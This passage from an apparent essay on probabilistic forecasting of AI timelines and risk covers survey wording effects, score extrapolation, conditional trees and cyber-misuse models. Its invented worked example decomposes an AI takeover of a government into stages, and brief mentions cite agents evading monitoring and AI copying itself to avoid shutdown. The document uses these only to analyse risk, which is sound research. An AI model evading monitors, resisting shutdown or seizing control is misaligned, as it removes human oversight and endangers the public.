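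Occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every occupation too, so the date forecast for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The survey answers analysed in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* conflict sharply with this. The forecast for tasks reaches 50 percent in 2047, but the forecast for occupations doesn't reach even 20 percent until 2051. Combining the two sets of answers, with some other changes in method, gives a median of 2073.

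Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to differences in the wording. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People answered the question about all occupations after forecasting the automation of four specific ones, including surgeon, and then of one they expected to be among the last. That probably led them to look for the hardest case, just as a minimum depends only on the lowest value, while "every task" may have made them think of AI's general level. Wording also had large effects elsewhere in the survey. People who named a year for a 50 percent chance of AI doing every task put it 17 years away, while probabilities given for fixed years implied 34.

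The public also distinguishes AI's ability to do something impressive from its ability to do a whole job. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39 percent of American adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while only 5 percent of American workers expect it to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own work by then. These answers are compatible because a discovery may need only a few very strong abilities, while most jobs need many adequate ones.

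### From a score to a date

To get a date for AGI from a score of 57 percent, a forecaster has to assume how fast the remaining 43 points will come. The simplest assumption is a constant rate. The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. At that pace, the remaining points would take 42 months, and AI would reach 100 percent in early 2029. The 57 percent is not the probability of AGI or the share of the work already done.

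Applying the same assumption to each ability gives a very different answer. Reading and mathematics already have full scores and can add nothing more.

| Ability | Points gained | Points missing | Full score at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 | 3 | 2026 |
| Auditory processing | 6 | 4 | 2027 |
| General knowledge | 1 | 1 | 2028 |
| Visual processing | 4 | 6 | 2029 |
| Working memory | 2 | 6 | 2032 |
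| Long-term memory retrieval | 0 | 6 | Never |
| Speed | 0 | 7 | Never |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 10 | Never |

More than half of the missing points are in abilities on which GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4. The forecast of 2029 assumes that these abilities will start to improve as quickly as the others did. A forecast of "never" is no more believable, because two models are too few to show that an ability has stopped improving.

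Khoja and Hiscott judge each gap separately instead of using a straight line. They expect ordinary research to close every gap except memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. Some of the gaps have a common cause. On one visual IQ test, for example, the best models score 15 to 40 points higher when they get the puzzles as text instead of pictures, so better perception would also raise the score for reasoning.

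Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gives a 50 percent chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, he writes that newer models have made him more confident. A total above 95 percent is possible only if every ability is above half of its full score, so requiring such a high total is almost like requiring a chain of conditions. If the breakthrough in memory had a 60 percent chance of coming in time, everything else together would need an 83 percent chance for the 50 percent forecast to hold.

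Any such extrapolation also assumes that the effort behind past progress will continue. According to 80,000 Hours, the exponential growth in investment and research staff will probably run into limits around 2030, so AI progress will either lead to AGI by about then or slow down considerably. The extrapolation further assumes that the tests keep measuring the same thing. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that companies sometimes train models on material very similar to the tests, which raises the scores without improving the underlying ability.

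For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks from real occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the spring of 2024 to above 70 percent in the summer of 2025. If recent trends persist, which they state as their main assumption, they expect AI to complete most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient quality 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030.

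Forecasting the effect on jobs from that range requires a further assumption about how failures combine. If a job consists of 20 such tasks, any one failure spoils the result, and failures are independent, AI completes the whole job between 8 and 54 percent of the time. If a person can spot and redo the failed tasks with little effort, the average success rate is a better guide to how much work AI can take over.

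## Building an estimate that uses both methods

A score such as GPT-5's 57 percent can be evidence about one stage of a chain. A forecaster can therefore use both methods, adding up the evidence for each necessary condition to estimate its probability and then multiplying those probabilities.

1. Write down a direct estimate and put it aside. Then define the outcome and deadline so precisely that people who disagree about AI would agree on whether it had happened.
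2. List the stages on the main route to the outcome, and remove any that the route can do without.
3. Look for a common cause that affects several stages. Estimate its probability first, then estimate each stage twice, once with the common cause and once without it.
4. If there are several pieces of evidence about a stage, combine them in a scorecard.
5. Add the other routes, including one for anything unforeseen.
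6. Break the opposite outcome into steps as well, and check whether the two versions agree.
7. Compare the result with the direct estimate and look for the reason for any gap.

### An invented example

All the numbers and evidence in this example are invented. A forecaster directly estimates a 20 percent chance that by the end of 2050, AI systems will run the government of a G20 country and nobody there will be able to overrule them.

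The main route is an AI system seizing power, which requires three stages. Somebody has to deploy a system capable of taking over a country, such a system has to try, and people have to fail to stop it. The forecaster considers adding capable robots as a fourth stage but leaves them out because a system could pay or threaten people to do physical work.

All three stages are more likely if AI developers are in a close race, because they would build faster, test less and hesitate to shut down a profitable system. The forecaster gives such a race a 40 percent chance. Each stage probability in the table assumes that the stages above it hold.

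| Stage | With a race | Without a race | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody deploys a capable system | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| Such a system tries to take over | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| People fail to stop it | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The probability of a seizure is 0.4 × 0.18 + 0.6 × 0.03, or 9 percent. Multiplying the averages gives only 7 percent, because it leaves out how each completed stage makes a race more likely. If all three stages hold, the probability that there was a race is 80 percent.

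The 0.4 probability that people fail to stop the system in a race comes from a scorecard. The forecaster starts with odds of 1 to 3 that they would fail. In tests, AI agents have often evaded monitoring, which the forecaster considers twice as likely if people would fail as if they would succeed, a likelihood ratio of 2. Security teams have also been slow to notice human intruders, which the forecaster gives a ratio of 1.5. But developers can cut off a model within a minute, which gets a ratio of 2/3. Multiplying the starting odds by all three ratios, which is the same as adding log-odds, gives 2 to 3, or 40 percent. Without a race, the starting odds are 1 to 8, and the same evidence raises them to 1 to 4, or 20 percent. The ratios are guesses, since nobody has a record of past takeovers, but a critic can dispute one of them instead of the whole forecast.

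AI could also gain control without a seizure, if officials hand over nearly all decisions and then find that they can't take them back. The forecaster gives these two stages 0.3 and 0.2 with a race, and 0.2 and 0.1 without one. Counting only the cases in which no system has seized power, this route adds

0.4 × 0.82 × 0.06 + 0.6 × 0.97 × 0.02 = 0.031

The forecaster also allows a 2 percent chance that AI gains control in some unforeseen way if it doesn't do so by either of these routes. This adds 1.8 percentage points and brings the total to 13.9 percent. The 2 percent is the least reliable input and may well be too low, since even mechanics who saw a shortened fault tree moved less than half of the missing branches' share into "other."

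To see which input matters most, the forecaster halves and then doubles each input's odds while holding the others fixed. Changing odds is fairer than adding ten percentage points to every input, which would multiply the 2 percent input by six but barely change the 90 percent one. The table shows five of the twelve inputs, including the three with the largest effect.

| Input | Estimate | Total if its odds halve | Total if its odds double |
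|---|---|---|---|
| There is a close race | 40% | 11.2% | 16.9% |
| People fail to stop the system, with a race | 40% | 11.4% | 16.7% |
| A system tries to take over, with a race | 50% | 11.7% | 16.1% |
| Unforeseen route | 2% | 13.0% | 15.6% |
| Somebody deploys a capable system, with a race | 90% | 13.3% | 14.2% |

Research on whether there will be a race, or on how well people could stop a system during one, would therefore improve the forecast much more than research on whether a race would produce capable systems.

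Next, the forecaster considers what would keep people in control. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that developers will be able to tell reliably whether a system would try to take over, and a 50 percent chance that everyone who could build such a system would then use the test. The forecaster gives people a 98 percent chance of keeping control if both conditions hold, and a 70 percent chance if either fails. The overall chance of keeping control is then 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 78 percent, which leaves a 22 percent risk instead of 14.

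As with Soares's survival chain, the result depends on what happens when a condition fails. The two versions would agree if the 70 percent were 81 percent. The forecaster can now investigate the much narrower question of whether the risk in a world without reliable and universal testing is closer to 19 or 30 percent.

The direct estimate of 20 percent is closer to the survival version. The forecaster may realize that this estimate included cases where dictators use obedient AI, which the definition excludes, and lower it. The estimate may also have reflected a real danger that the chain leaves out. If the forecaster can't explain the gap, it is better to report a range of 14 to 22 percent than to pick one of the three figures.

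### Mixed scores for research projects

Companies can combine the two methods in a score as well as in a probability, by multiplying the factors that nothing else can make up for and adding the ones that can substitute for each other. Mitchell and colleagues similarly multiply a project's average opportunity score by its average feasibility score.

Suppose a company scores solar paint 0.1 for surviving the weather and 0.9 for safety, and treats both as essential. It also scores the paint 0.9 for price, 0.9 for ease of use and 0.3 for color, and treats these three as interchangeable. The mixed score multiplies the two essential scores by the average of the other three, which gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.063. A perfect score for color would raise it only to 0.084, while a perfect score for surviving the weather would raise it to 0.63.

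The Effective Altruism Forum post *weighted factor models consider using the geometric mean* gives a test for when to multiply scores instead of adding them. If a fall from 3 to 1 on one factor matters more than a rise from 7 to 9 on another of equal weight, adding is misleading, and the post recommends a weighted geometric mean.

According to *Computational Analysis of Scoring Models for R and D Project Selection*, many authors recommended multiplying because it spreads projects over a wider range of scores. This is a weaker reason, since a wider range makes projects easier to tell apart but doesn't make the ranking more accurate. The paper found that adding had important advantages, and it described the arbitrary way people built these models as a more serious problem than either formula.

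The mixed rule has a clear logic, but Mitchell and colleagues report no test of their version.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute developed conditional trees, which resemble the step with the race. Each node is an event that makes the final outcome more or less likely, and the forecaster estimates the outcome's probability with and without that event. The outcome can usually happen either way, so most nodes are favorable or unfavorable factors rather than necessary conditions.

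*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used the method to look for early signs of human extinction caused by AI, defined as AI reducing the population below 5,000 before 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Most interviews traced one path of increasingly strong warning signs at three dates. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast of extinction.

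These estimates give a question's value of information, which is high if the answer is uncertain and would change the forecast a lot. In the invented example, the total risk is 24 percent with a race and 7 percent without one. Learning whether there will be a race has a 40 percent chance of raising the forecast by about 11 points and a 60 percent chance of lowering it by 7 points. The average size of the change is 8.5 points. A sign that would double the estimated risk but has a one in a million chance of appearing would be worth almost nothing by this measure.

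McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average, a difference that would arise by chance only 2.5 percent of the time. The best of the 13 asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. Learning the answer would be expected to remove about 6 percent of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.3 percent for the best popular question.

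This is evidence that the interviews produce useful questions, but not that the resulting risk estimates are accurate. The measure relies on how much eight people expected to change their minds, and they made some of their estimates in a minute or less. People may also update more or less on a real event than they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues plan to check this when the questions begin to resolve in 2030. The comparison also somewhat favored the interview questions, because forecasting sites don't choose questions for how informative they are about extinction. Anyone can now forecast several of the questions in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series that includes the risk of extinction with and without each of four warning signs.

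### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics to work out why they disagreed. All the concerned participants were domain experts, while nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

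The two groups nearly agreed on one stage, giving a 90 and an 88 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40 percent chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI, and the skeptics gave 30 percent. Much of the disagreement about 2100 is therefore about timing.

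The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. The institute did not ask how the cruxes were correlated, so nobody can calculate how much of the gap several answers together would close. If the cruxes all share a common cause, a second positive answer would add much less than the first.

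The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics doubted were useful for forecasting. A commenter noted that the concerned group began its summary by saying that survival requires many things to go right, and that the skeptics left this out when they summarized the concerned position. Each group may have broken a different outcome into steps, as Carlsmith and Soares did. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes one remedy, which is to run the other person's model with your own probabilities.

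The collaboration showed that well-informed people can understand each other's arguments and still disagree by a factor of more than 100. It couldn't determine who was right, and most of its questions won't resolve until 2030.

### Bayesian networks for cyberattacks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which arrows run from each event to the events whose probabilities directly depend on it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use such networks to estimate how much AI increases the harm from its misuse. They work at SaferAI, an organization that studies AI risk management. Their method includes most of the steps in the invented example:

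- They multiply the probabilities of steps that an attack needs, and leave out steps that would only help.
- They combine alternative routes by a separate rule, which depends on whether an attacker can try several or only one.
- They can represent a common cause, such as the attacker's skill, as an event with arrows to all the steps it affects.
- They use AI systems' results on standard tests as evidence about individual steps.

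For the last of these, they ask experts to suppose that a certain test task is the hardest one an AI can solve reliably. The experts then estimate, for example, the chance that criminals with access to that AI could write a particular kind of malware. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), did this for a single input.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models, ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage. Each run of the simulation takes all its inputs from one expert, which preserves the correlations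 between that expert's answers. The health economist's simulation of AI risk did not do this at first.

The cyber models also have a weakness in that the experts estimate each step given only the step before it and the AI's test results. Murray and colleagues argue that this gives the same total as conditioning on all the earlier steps, because the attack fails if any step fails. That is true only if the earlier steps add no further information. In Tsun's example with two coins, conditioning each toss only on the previous one gives a 34 percent chance of three heads instead of the correct 38 percent. Including the AI's test results reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because attackers with the same AI still differ in skill.

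Engineers usually add a "leak" term to such models to cover unforeseen causes, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. They also model only a few of the hundreds of possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, so they don't estimate total risk.

They have tested parts of the process. In one test, they gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, and noticing a planted error is easier than noticing that an honest estimate is too low.

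For one of the nine models, Murray and colleagues compared nine human experts with language models simulating experts. The two groups' probabilities differed by 6 percent on average, but the language models' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimates of how much AI increased total damage were sometimes more than ten times as high as the language models'. Even if the groups had agreed, that wouldn't have shown that either was right, and nobody has yet compared the models' forecasts with actual attacks. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They hope to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers, which would be a much better test.

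### What the extra detail costs

A simple chain of three stages needs three numbers. The invented example needs 12, plus the likelihood ratios in the scorecard. Adding a second common cause, such as how hard alignment is, would raise the 12 to 24, because the forecaster would have to estimate each stage under four combinations of causes. For SaferAI's ransomware model, each expert had to give up to 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with a range and a reason for every estimate.

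More detail can also reduce accuracy. Murray and colleagues warn that when experts estimate very narrow steps, each may imagine a different way of carrying out the attack, and the combined figure may not describe any real attack. They therefore stop dividing a step when there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how attackers do it.

A long calculation can also make a forecast look more precise than it is. In the invented example, changing one input at a time kept the total between about 11 and 17 percent. But a forecaster who is too optimistic or too pessimistic about everything will get all the inputs wrong in the same direction. Halving the odds of all twelve inputs lowers the total to 4 percent, and doubling them raises it to 36 percent. Reporting 13.9 percent without the range of 4 to 36 percent would be misleading.

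With so many inputs, a forecaster can also adjust the answer through changes that each look reasonable. Suppose the forecaster lowers the chance of a race from 40 to 30 percent, the chance of failing to stop a system during a race from 40 to 30 percent, and the chance of the unforeseen route from 2 to 1 percent. The total then falls from 14 to 10 percent. Raising the original inputs by the same amounts increases the total to 19 percent.

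The last two steps of the procedure make this easier because they let the forecaster revise the inputs after seeing the total. To limit the problem, the forecaster should record all the inputs before multiplying them, then note each later change, the reason for it and its effect on the total. A second person can also fill in the same model without seeing the first set of numbers. If the forecaster's changes all move the total toward the direct estimate, the agreement between the two is not evidence that either is right.
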